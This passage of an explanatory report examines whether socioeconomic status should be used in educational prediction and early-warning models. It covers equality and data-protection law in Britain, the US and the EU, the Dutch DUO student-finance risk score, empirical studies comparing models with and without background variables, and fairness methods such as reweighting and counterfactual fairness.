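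Britain's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Socioeconomic status is not on the list. If a model marks a student down for her parents' income, she can't bring a claim under the Act on that ground, though she might have one if the model puts her ethnic group at a particular disadvantage.

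Section 1 of the Act instead requires ministers, government departments and councils to have due regard, when making strategic decisions, to the desirability of reducing inequalities of outcome that result from socio-economic disadvantage. This duty doesn't apply to individual schools or universities. A council buying an early-warning system for all its schools might have to consider the effect on poor pupils, but the Act gives those pupils no right to damages if the council doesn't.

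Parliament passed section 1 in 2010, but governments have to bring it into force separately. It has applied in Scotland since April 2018 and in Wales since March 2021. An earlier British government refused to bring it into force in England, objecting that the duty required no specific action, could become a "tick-box exercise", and aimed at equal outcomes instead of equal opportunities (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Equality Public Sector*). The present government has promised to bring it into force, and a minister repeated the promise on 29 April 2026, when the duty still did not apply in England (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026).

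### Wealth and the US Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws but does not list protected attributes, so the courts have decided which classifications need closer review. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Most other classifications need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

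In San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez (1973), the Supreme Court had to decide which test applied to discrimination based on wealth. Texas funded its schools partly from local property taxes. In 1967–68, the poor district of Edgewood taxed property at a higher rate than nearby Alamo Heights but had $356 to spend per pupil, compared with $594 in Alamo Heights. Parents argued that this discriminated against the poor and interfered with a fundamental right to education.

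The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It found no clearly defined class of poor people, partly because poor families didn't necessarily live in the districts with the least taxable property. It considered the residents of those districts a "large, diverse, and amorphous" class that lacked the history of deliberate mistreatment or the political powerlessness that would justify special protection. The Court also held that education wasn't a fundamental right under the Constitution, at least where the state hadn't denied it altogether. The lower test therefore applied, and Texas passed it because local control of schools was a legitimate purpose.

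The objections about thresholds and politics already appear in the judgment. Its holding that wealth isn't a suspect classification also favours poor students in one way, because a public university can give preference to low-income applicants without meeting the test it would face for race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes, also doesn't mention income.

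### High-risk education systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Annex III classes an education system as high-risk if it is meant to decide admissions or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The annex doesn't mention dropout prediction. An early-warning system would be easier to bring under the Act if a school used its scores to steer students' learning or choose their level.

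The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, keep logs, achieve appropriate accuracy and make human oversight possible. It must also examine its data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A school that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

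None of these duties forbids SES as a feature. The duty to examine data may require the provider to look for bias against poor students, depending on how one reads it. The EU's main discrimination directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not SES. However, the Charter prohibits discrimination based on property and social origin, and the duty extends to harm to fundamental rights, so a provider that tested its model only for bias by ethnicity and sex would be taking a legal risk.

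These rules aren't yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them in July 2026 by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* confirms that this date applies to education systems.

### Data protection law

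Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats parental income or education as ordinary personal data. Article 9 puts stricter limits on "special categories", which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use data in these categories only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. To use data on socioeconomic status, it needs one of the general legal bases and must collect no more than its purpose requires.

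This makes SES easier to use and to audit. A school that has good reason to record parents' education can check whether its model more often misses students whose parents have little schooling. To run the same check for ethnicity, it first has to find an exception that lets it hold the data. The AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias, and the July 2026 amendments extended it. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary and with strong safeguards.

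Some socioeconomic data may still qualify for the stricter protection given to special categories. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this protection can cover information that reveals a special category indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses sexual orientation. A record of the benefits a family receives may describe its income and also reveal that a parent is disabled.

Unlike the GDPR, American rules single out income. Under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, schools need a parent's consent before they require a pupil to answer a survey about family income that is funded by the US Department of Education. The same rule covers political beliefs and mental health problems, but not race. It exempts income questions that the law requires to determine eligibility for a programme or financial assistance.

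### When help for poor students looks like a preference by race

SES can reveal race, just as other features can reveal SES. Average incomes differ between ethnic groups, and many neighbourhoods are segregated. In the United States, people have recently raised this concern about programmes meant to help poor students.

In a July 2025 memorandum, the US Department of Justice warned organisations that receive federal money, including most schools and universities, against "unlawful proxies". These are neutral criteria that an organisation deliberately substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. One example was recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up. The department did not rule out help for low-income students, but said that such a programme must apply uniformly and not target places or groups to achieve a racial result. The department's *Justice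 Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) describes the recommendations as non-binding best practices, but presents them as a way to avoid losing federal grants.

Under the memorandum, whether a proxy is unlawful depends on why it is used. If two universities gave the same advantage to applicants from the same poor district, one to reach poor students and the other to admit more Black students, only the second would be using an unlawful proxy. An outsider who saw only the model and its features couldn't tell the two universities apart.

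A federal appeals court had been more permissive in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board (2023). Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance exam, reserved places for the best applicants from each middle school, and begun to consider factors such as eligibility for free or reduced-price meals. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The court upheld the policy by two votes to one, holding that seeking a more diverse intake by race-neutral means did not amount to an intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024.

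Legal uncertainty can matter even where no court has ruled. The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test, used to offer admissions offices a free tool called Landscape. It gave the same kinds of information about every applicant's high school and neighbourhood, such as median family income and crime rates, but not the applicant's race. An earlier version combined the information into one number, which critics called an "adversity score". According to Higher Ed Dive, the College Board replaced that number with separate scores for schools and neighbourhoods and published its methods.

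The College Board withdrew its admissions tool Landscape in September 2025. Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure* notes that the College Board didn't directly cite government pressure. Edward Blum, whose organisation won the 2023 case against Harvard, said that any tool that let universities "consider race by proxy" was a legal and reputational risk. In an article summarised by the University of Maryland College of Education's *RIP Landscape*, education professor Julie Park called the tool race-neutral and argued that withdrawing it would hurt efforts to admit more low-income students.

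Both descriptions can be accurate. Landscape had no race data, but neighbourhood income correlates with race wherever housing is segregated. Like other area measures, it is also a fairly crude guide to which families are poor. A university that wants to help poor students and reduce its legal risk would do better to use family income, which identifies those students more directly and probably depends less on where ethnic groups live. Many universities already have this information, but only for applicants who request financial aid.

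### The Dutch student finance checks

In the Netherlands, the use of features related to social background harmed ethnic minorities, and nobody had to prove that the harm was intentional. The student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* puts the difference at €2,300 a year. Some students claim the larger grant while living at home, so from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help choose whom to investigate.

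The score had three features and needed no machine learning. It gave more points to students in vocational education, younger students, and those who lived near their parents (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Scores ranged from 0 to 180, and DUO classed students with 60 or more as high risk. Ethnicity was not a feature, but vocational students were more likely than university students to have a non-European migration background, and so were students who lived within 10 kilometres of their parents.

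Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the problem without data on ethnicity. Their clustering algorithm used only the three features and the classifications to repeatedly split the 2014 students into clusters with different rates of high-risk classification. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

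| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students mainly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures can be used to estimate the gap that the three features alone would produce, assuming that within each cluster DUO classed students as high risk at the same rate whatever their origin. Of the roughly 40,900 students with a non-European background, 3% of 5,600, 19% of 20,900 and 50% of 14,400 would be classed as high risk. That is about 11,300 students, or 28%. The same calculation gives 18% for all other students. The real gap was larger. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students with a non-European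 background were twice as likely to receive a high-risk label. The clusters are coarse, and the estimate ignores any differences within them.

Erasmus Magazine also reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk was low. Human decisions therefore added to the disparity the score had created.

A system with unequal selection rates can be lawful in Europe, because an organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its method is appropriate and necessary. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, and a student whose room is near her parents' home is plausibly more likely to be living with them than one whose room is 100 kilometres away. But the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had chosen its risk factors from "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, according to DataGuidance.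 DUO might have had a defence if it had shown that each factor identified real misuse and that a less harmful method wouldn't have worked as well.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) says that the score was more likely to flag vocational students, as well as racialised groups, as high-risk. In the Netherlands, type of education depends partly on family income, since teachers have tended to recommend lower tracks to poor pupils. Yet a vocational student of Dutch descent would have found it harder to bring a discrimination case, because the Dutch Equal Treatment Act lists race but not SES.

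The government apologised in 2024 and decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands. In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 2 April, the minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages because DUO had breached the ban on discrimination and the GDPR. The state plans to offer €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 students who lost money, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. It plans to offer €500 to about 12,000 who had a home visit but no penalty. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. The offers don't depend on ethnicity, so vocational students of Dutch descent whom the score helped to select will get them too. So will students who really were living with their parents, because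 DUO had obtained the evidence against them unlawfully.

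## Whether background variables belong in the model

In most countries, schools may lawfully include parental education or family income in their prediction models. Learning analytics researchers disagree about whether they should. Some would include socioeconomic status as a feature because it describes conditions that affect students' results. Others would keep it out of the model and use it only in a fairness audit, which compares the model's errors across groups. A few would use it during training to constrain the learning algorithm, so that it avoids rules with very unequal results for richer and poorer students.

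Practice is just as divided. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues report in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) that about half of the educational data mining papers that analyse demographic data use them as predictors, and almost as many use them to check models. "Demographic" here includes SES as well as characteristics such as gender and race. Among commercial products, the at-risk model in PowerSchool's student records system uses demographic features, while the BrightBytes and Infinite Campus models do not.

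### Dropout models with and without background

The largest direct comparison is in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021). They had records on 93,457 residential students at a large American public university and 24,198 students taking its degrees online. They predicted which students would not return a year after first enrolling. One model used 58 features, including high school grades, test scores and first-term results. The other used the same features except gender, membership of an under-represented ethnic minority, first-generation status and high financial need. They trained both models on earlier intakes and tested them on the students who entered in autumn 2018.

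| | Online, with the four | Online, without | Residential, with the four | Residential, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Recall (dropouts identified) | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Returning students identified | 82.4% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and fairness barely changed. The residential models had unequal recall for all four attributes, whether or not they used those attributes as features.

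Individual rankings did move a little. When the model included the four attributes, first-generation residential students fell by an average of 62 places in the ranking by dropout risk, and other students rose by 27. This relative shift of 89 places is 0.6% of the list of 14,275 students. Among online students, high-need students fell by 60 places and others rose by about 105, a relative shift of 2.4%.

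Yu and colleagues interpret this as a small gain in fairness, because groups with lower dropout rates moved up the risk list and disadvantaged groups mostly moved down. That interpretation is questionable for an early-warning system. If the university phones the 500 highest-ranked students to offer help, a first-generation student who falls 62 places may no longer get a call, even though first-generation residential students dropped out more often (17.9% against 13.5%).

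### The colour-blindness argument

Yu and colleagues favour including the attributes even though they found little effect. They argue that background features capture inequalities in society, and that deliberately leaving them out "can be construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology", which critics consider a racist way of preserving the status quo.

A similar argument applies to income. Suppose two students each miss 20 days of school, one because she looks after her brothers while her mother works shifts. If a model lists only the absences, a counsellor may conclude that neither student cares about school. Baker and colleagues accept that a model built on attendance, grades and behaviour can lead staff to blame students for the effects of their circumstances.

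They reply that including the attribute can do the same kind of damage. A teacher who reads "low income" as a reason for a student's risk may decide that the family doesn't value education, or that the school can't do anything. They also cite the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, whose work Yu and colleagues' side of the debate relies on. One habit he describes is explaining racial inequality by poverty or class alone, and a model that includes income but not race could encourage it.

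The charge seems weak against a university that leaves SES out of its model but publishes dropout rates by income and audits the model for differences by income, and it is much stronger against one that collects no SES data.

A better argument for inclusion is that the same feature can mean different things for different students. Suppose two applicants both score 60 on an entrance test, but only one had a year of paid coaching. In past records, coached students with a 60 finished the course with an average mark of 62, and uncoached students with 68. If the two groups were equally common, a model with no information on coaching would predict 65 for both applicants, 3 marks too low for the uncoached one. Family income would let the model correct part of this error, because richer families buy more coaching. Baker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others in which including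 race made models substantially better at predicting college grades. Baker's group suggests that the gain may have been larger there because Kleinberg's models had fewer other features than Yu's.

### The case for leaving SES out

Baker and colleagues base their own case on three arguments, the first of which concerns what staff can do with a prediction. A counsellor needs to know why a student is at risk, and a school can work on attendance but can't change a family's income. When the two are correlated, an algorithm may put weight on income that it would otherwise have put on attendance. It will then keep rating the student as at risk after her attendance has recovered.

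For example, suppose a model that uses only absences adds 3 percentage points of risk for each week missed, while a model that also uses family income adds 2 points per week, plus 6 points for low income. A low-income student who has missed six weeks gets 18 extra points from either model. If she then attends every day, the first model removes all 18 points, but the second leaves her with 6. Baker and colleagues call this "a form of demographic destiny".

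But the second model may be right. If students from poor families also leave school for reasons unrelated to attendance, such as having to earn money, then perfect attendance won't remove all of the extra risk. In that case, the first model counts part of the effect of poverty as an effect of attendance, and so exaggerates what better attendance would achieve. A school deciding between an attendance officer and a hardship fund would want the second estimate, although an algorithm trained only to predict accurately won't reliably separate the two effects. The school can also keep income in the calculation and show counsellors only the reasons they can act on. Many accepted features, such as last year's grades, can't be changed either.

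The next objection is that the labels may be biased. Baker and colleagues describe a conference paper that predicted course grades more accurately by using an unnamed demographic feature. During the question period, the researchers revealed that the feature was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group had received lower course grades. The model was more accurate because it reproduced what looked like biased marking, and telling the same instructors that these students were at risk would have done little to solve the problem.

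Biased labels are a good reason to distrust accuracy as the only test, but a weaker reason to delete the attribute, because the labels stay biased without it. Suppose teachers give children of non-graduates 3 fewer marks for the same work. A model without parental education can still learn part of that penalty from features such as postcode. A model with parental education can learn the penalty explicitly, and the school can then remove it by entering "graduate" for every student when it makes predictions. This works only if all 3 marks are bias. If one of them reflects a real disadvantage, such as having nowhere quiet to revise before the final exam, the procedure removes that too, and the school can't separate the two from marks alone.

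Researchers can study the problem when they have a second, less biased label. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) use a dataset of 856 students that contains both the students' real results and other people's guesses about them. They train models on the guesses and test them on the real results, with sex and parents' education as sensitive attributes. Correcting for bias can then make a model more accurate, although the same correction would make the model look less accurate if it were tested on the guesses. Defrance et al. acknowledge that some bias probably remains in the real results.

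The last objection is that demographic categories are crude. In Britain, "White" includes Roma and Irish Traveller pupils, whose circumstances often differ greatly from those of the majority. SES categories have the same weakness. Mina's father, for example, has a master's degree and drives a taxi, so a model that relied heavily on first-generation status would underestimate her risk. Baker and colleagues point out that relying on these categories can also hurt students from better-off families. A wealthy boy with failing grades and many absences might get a low risk score because wealthy boys usually graduate, and so miss out on help.

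The obvious answer is to use better measures, such as parents' years of education instead of a yes-or-no category, combined with occupation and income. More importantly, the objection also applies to audits. If first-generation status is too crude to predict Mina's results, it is also too crude to show whether the model works for students like her.

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers use demographic features sparingly and explain why the known risks don't apply in their case. The replies above weaken their arguments about actionability and categories more than the one about labels. But all of the replies are defenses of features expected to improve predictions in some way, and demographic features often don't.

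### Four datasets, with and without background

In 2023, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues ran the comparison on four public datasets in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* (EDM is educational data mining). They divided the features into background features, study features such as earlier grades and activity, and other features, then trained models on different combinations. The table gives the results for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Linear models showed a similar pattern.

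| Dataset | Measure | Simple guess | Background only | Study only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,411 Colombian engineering students | Typical error in exam points (lower is better) | 23.1 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Portuguese schools, 1,044 records | Typical error in marks out of 20 (lower is better) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 480 pupils, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
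| 22,437 Open University students | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The F1 score combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. The simple guess is to predict the average mark, or the most common result, for everyone.

Adding background variables made almost no difference on any dataset once a model had study features. In the Portuguese data, the boosted trees did slightly worse with them, but the difference was smaller than the variation between test runs. Cohausz and colleagues recommend leaving background variables out whenever enough information on past performance or activity is available.

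Not every row is good evidence about SES. The background features for the pupils in Kuwait and Jordan were gender, nationality, place of birth and which parent was responsible for the child, so that row provides little evidence about income or class. In the Open University data, the simple guess that everyone passes identifies no failing students but still scores 0.81, which is possible only if the score treats passing as the positive class. Background features could therefore rank students by their risk of failing somewhat better than chance without changing the score.

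The result also depends on what counts as background. In the Portuguese data, Cohausz and colleagues put home internet access, paid extra lessons, travel time to school and educational support from the family in the demographic group, on the grounds that socioeconomic factors strongly influence all four. They counted study time and absences as study features, although a student who has a job or looks after younger siblings has less control over both. A stricter researcher could move these to the demographic group too, which would leave a much poorer set of study features to test.

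The usefulness of background variables also depends on when the prediction is made. The study features in the Portuguese data include the student's grades from the first two periods of the same school year, which closely predict the final grade. A university that sorts new students into support tiers at enrolment has nothing comparable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies a system of this kind, whose recorded features include first-generation status and funding source. Cohausz and colleagues accept that background variables may help when study data are scarce.

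They also found that models use background features even when accurate prediction doesn't require them. In models with both kinds of feature, between 8% and 32% of the total weight fell on background. Several different rules can be equally accurate, and training doesn't favour the one that ignores a student's family. This supports Baker and colleagues' worry about actionability, because a counsellor who looked up the reasons for such a model's prediction would often find background features that the prediction didn't need.

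Cohausz and colleagues also deleted the background terms from their linear models without retraining them, and 33% of the Open University predictions changed. That figure probably exaggerates the influence of background, because the deletion could have pushed many predictions in the same direction.

### Why a model without SES can still follow it

A model without SES can still reflect SES, even if adding it would not improve accuracy. The Colombian data show why. Comparing the squared errors in the table with that of the simple guess gives the share of variation that each set of features accounts for. Background alone accounts for 1 − (20.4 ÷ 23.1)², or about 22%. Study features account for 61%, and the two together for 62%. So about 21 of the 22 percentage points that background accounts for are also available from the study features, which here are scores from an exam in the last year of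 school.

At Yu and colleagues' university, background added nothing for a different reason. When they predicted dropout from the four attributes alone, in every combination, the fit was close to zero (0.006 on a scale where 0 means no improvement on guessing). When they predicted each attribute from the remaining features, only gender was encoded there to any real extent. First-generation status and financial need contained little information about dropout to begin with. Comparing models with and without background would give the same result at both universities, but training a model on background alone is an easy way to tell the two situations apart.

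Suppose a school has 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer students, and 100 of the richer and 300 of the poorer students averaged below 50 last year. In both groups, 80% of the students below 50 will fail this year's exam, and so will 5% of the rest. Adding SES to a model that already uses last year's marks won't improve its predictions, because students with the same marks fail equally often whatever their background. A model that flags everyone below 50 will flag three times as many poorer students as richer ones. It will find 240 of the 275 poorer students who fail (87%), but only 80 of the 125 richer ones (64%).

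Later experiments on the four real datasets gave much the same result. They compared groups by how often they got the favourable prediction, or by their average prediction, and divided the lowest group's figure by the highest group's. Averaged over all the background features, this ratio was 0.90 in the Colombian data and 0.87 in the Portuguese data, whether or not the model included background. Removing background raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.82 in the Open University data and from 0.42 to 0.59 in the small dataset from Kuwait and Jordan, the only large change.

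Removing background features can even widen a gap. In the Portuguese data, it lowered the fraction for groups with different travel times to school from 0.87 to 0.80. The coaching example shows how this could happen. If family background distorts a feature such as a test score but does not affect the outcome itself, a model needs the background information to correct the distortion.

Deleting SES guarantees that two students whose other features are identical get the same prediction. Deletion is enough if that is the school's aim, but a school that wants equal recall or equal selection rates has to measure them.

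### Audits by SES

An audit needs SES data for students whose outcomes are known, and those data are often incomplete. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) uses answers from 118,971 pupils on Eedi, a platform for mathematics questions. Only 29% of them had a record of whether they qualified for free school meals or the pupil premium, which is extra school funding for disadvantaged children. The pupils with a record may not be typical of the rest.

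Even with complete records, one school is usually too small to compare the model's recall between groups reliably. If 40 disadvantaged students and 60 others will fail, and the model's true recall is 80% for both groups, the standard error of the difference in measured recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about 8 percentage points. The school could easily measure a gap of up to 16 points in either direction by chance alone. A state or a software company can pool data from many schools and get a usable answer, which is a reason to make them responsible for the audit.

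An audit also leaves open what to do about a gap. The school can collect better data on the students it misses, stop using the model, or change how it trains the model.

### SES as a training constraint

Ordinary training looks for the rule with the fewest errors. A common way of adding a constraint is to penalise unfairness as well, so that the algorithm minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in recall between richer and poorer students, and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. Suppose one rule has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.15, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.03. With λ at zero the algorithm chooses the first rule. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 0.215 and 0.213, so it chooses the second. The school needs SES data to train the model, but doesn't have to enter a new student's family income to get a prediction.

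Another method, reweighting, changes how much each past student counts. In *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) describe a student's weight as the rate of that student's outcome among all students divided by its rate in the student's own group. If 10 of 100 richer students and 40 of 100 poorer students fail, the overall failure rate is 25%. Each poorer student who failed gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625, and each richer student who failed gets 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5. The weighted failure rate is then 25% in both groups, so the algorithm is less likely to associate signs of poverty with failure.

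Weighting the records to equalise selection rates can be a mistake in an early-warning system. Poorer students in this example fail four times as often as other students, and a model trained on the weighted records will tend to flag fewer of them for help. Baker and colleagues warn that forcing equal selection rates can give staff false beliefs about how serious a group's problems are. They have fewer doubts about constraints that equalise errors. A constraint on recall would suit this system better, because it requires the model to find the same share of the failing students in each group, even when the groups fail at different rates.

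Schools can also keep the model unchanged and set different thresholds for poorer and richer students. Defrance and colleagues mention earlier research which found that, for the most accurate models, this balances accuracy and fairness at least as well as changing the training. However, the school then needs every student's SES when it makes a prediction, and two students with the same score can get different decisions because of their parents' income. The objection to using SES as a feature therefore applies here too.

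### Whether current models serve poorer students worse

Three recent studies treat area deprivation or parental education as a sensitive attribute. Together they don't establish that models make more mistakes about poorer students, but they aren't precise enough to rule it out.

Opoku and colleagues predicted whether 25,690 Open University students would pass, counting students who withdrew as failures. Among students who passed, the model correctly predicted a pass slightly more often for those classed as living in less deprived areas. Dropping the deprivation variable narrowed the difference, and most of the corrections they tried barely changed accuracy. This comparison only measures how often the model wrongly predicted that passing students would fail. It doesn't measure whether the model missed more of the failing students from poor areas, which Opoku and colleagues consider the more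 serious error.

The direction of the gap is also uncertain. The analysis classes the deprivation bands below 60% as less deprived. Britain's official deprivation rankings start with the most deprived area, so if the Open University's bands follow them, the labels are reversed and students from poorer areas had the small advantage.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audits four kinds of neural network that use a student's earlier work to predict how they will do on the next piece. On 3,965 Open University students, it found no significant difference by area deprivation in how well the models separated successes from failures. It did find differences by gender, which remained significant for three of the four networks after correction for multiple comparisons. This test would miss a model that ranked students well within each group but consistently scored one group too low.

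Area deprivation is a crude measure for such tests in any case. With the poverty rates in the earlier example, a model with recall 20 points lower for poor children than for others would show a gap of only about 5 points between the most deprived areas and the rest.

Parental education describes the family itself, but the evidence on it is weaker. *Beyond Performance* (2025) audits models trained on the Portuguese school data and finds fairly small differences in predicted pass rates for most single attributes, but a gap of up to 35 percentage points between groups defined by sex and mother's education together. The test set had only 79 students. If it was divided into four groups of about 20 with the same underlying chance of a predicted pass, a gap that large would still appear by chance slightly less than one time in ten. Predicted pass rates also don't measure errors, since a perfectly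 accurate model would show a gap wherever the real pass rates differed. The study then applied a training method meant to reduce bias, but only for gender and school, so it did not test whether the method would narrow the gap by mother's education.

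## Indicators, proxies and mediators

A school that leaves SES out of its model must still decide which remaining features reintroduce it. A feature can be related to SES in three main ways, which causal diagrams help to distinguish. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

An indicator is part of the measure of SES, as parents' education is in PISA's index, so it belongs inside the box marked "SES" in the diagram. A proxy has an arrow from SES but none to the label, so it predicts the label only because SES has a separate arrow to the label. A mediator has an arrow from SES and another to the label.

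Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference between a proxy and a mediator with two examples. "Government cheese", food aid that the US government used to give to poor families, is a proxy because it indicates poverty but doesn't itself cause students to drop out. If every poor family gets the cheese and no other family does, it predicts dropout exactly as well as poverty does, so removing poverty from a model that includes the cheese won't change its predictions. School absence is a mediator because poverty can cause absences, and absences make any student, rich or poor, more likely to drop out.

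Good evidence links poverty to absence. PACE's *Unpacking California's Chronic Absence Crisis Through 2024–25* (2026) reports that chronic absence (missing at least a tenth of the school year) rises with a school's share of disadvantaged students. However, a comparison between schools can't establish the cause.

Many features fit more than one category. Baker and colleagues give the example of whether the police have repeatedly stopped and searched a person without cause. In a model that predicts violent crime, this feature is mainly a proxy for race, but the experience might also affect the person's later behaviour. Home internet access is an indicator of SES that may also help with homework, and trials of free computers can help test whether it does. Attendance is often both a mediator and a proxy, because a model without family income will partly use absence to account for other effects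 of poverty.

### Explanatory attributes

Suppose poorer students miss an average of 14 school days a year and richer students miss 8, and each missed day lowers the final mark by one point. If nothing else differs, poorer students' marks will average 6 points lower. Researchers have proposed several standards for whether a model may reproduce such a gap.

In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders call a feature explanatory if it correlates with the sensitive attribute and gives objective information about the label. They imagine a university that accepts 41% of men and 19% of women. Most women (80%) apply to medicine and most men (80%) to computer science, which is easier to get into. But the university also favours men within each programme, accepting 25% of men and 15% of women in medicine, and 45% of men and 35% of women in computer science.

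To separate the two effects, they suppose that each programme had accepted both sexes at the midpoint of its two rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The university would then have accepted 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 percentage points of the 22-point gap, and a fair model has to remove the other 10.

By this standard, attendance would explain the entire 6-mark gap, and the model could use it freely. If teachers also gave poorer students 3 marks less for the same work, the gap would be 9 marks and the model would have to remove those 3.

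The statistics can't determine which features count as explanatory. Being recorded as a "wife" or "husband" may help predict income, but it is too close to gender to justify a pay gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), legal scholars who later adapted the idea want courts to choose case by case. The method also assumes that past discrimination acted directly on the decision and not through the explanatory feature.

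### Resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to causal diagrams. It defines a resolving variable as one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". From what the paper calls the skeptic viewpoint, every path from SES to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, so a school could use attendance only if it was prepared to defend doing so. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, so the school could use attendance until someone made a case against it.

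Their proxies include food aid and any other observable consequence of the sensitive attribute that is strongly correlated with it and that, in the modeller's view, shouldn't affect the prediction. Someone could count attendance as a proxy even though it affects grades. The modeller's view matters a great deal for SES, because SES probably influences most of what a school records. A skeptic would expect the school to justify nearly every feature in its model.

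Deleting a proxy may not be enough, because it can affect other features. Suppose paid coaching adds 5 points to a test score, but coached students score 12 points higher than others because they also come from richer families. Kilbertus and colleagues' method removes only the effect of the coaching itself:

prediction = λ × (score − 5 × coached),

where "coached" is 1 or 0 and the algorithm learns λ from the training data. A student then gets the same prediction whether or not she takes the coaching. A simple regression of scores on coaching would suggest subtracting all 12 points, but then taking the coaching would lower her adjusted score by 7. After the correct adjustment, coached students still average 7 points more, which the benevolent viewpoint allows.

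A skeptic may accept attendance as an input but object to other effects of SES. If both attendance and SES itself affect test scores, the model generally needs SES as an input to remove the direct effect of SES while keeping the effect of attendance.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter standard. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a student if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, after allowing for everything that would have been different as a result. Formally,

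P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the sensitive attribute, X is the student's other features and Ŷ is the prediction. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a different value and recalculating everything it influences. The equation must hold for every prediction y and every possible value a′.

Suppose a poorer student and a richer student each miss 14 days. The calculation has three steps:

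1. Estimate what SES doesn't account for. The poorer student missed exactly the average for poorer students, and the richer student missed 6 days more than the average for richer students.
2. Switch each student's SES in the diagram.
3. Recalculate. The poorer student would have missed 8 days if her family had been richer, and the richer student would have missed 20 if his had been poorer.

A counterfactually fair model may use the extra days, 0 for her and 6 for him, because they would be the same if the student's socioeconomic status were different. It may not use the total of 14 days that each student missed. If students with full attendance score 70 on average and the two groups are the same size, the average student misses 11 days and scores 59. The model therefore predicts 59 for the poorer student and 53 for the richer one, although the best forecast for both is 56.

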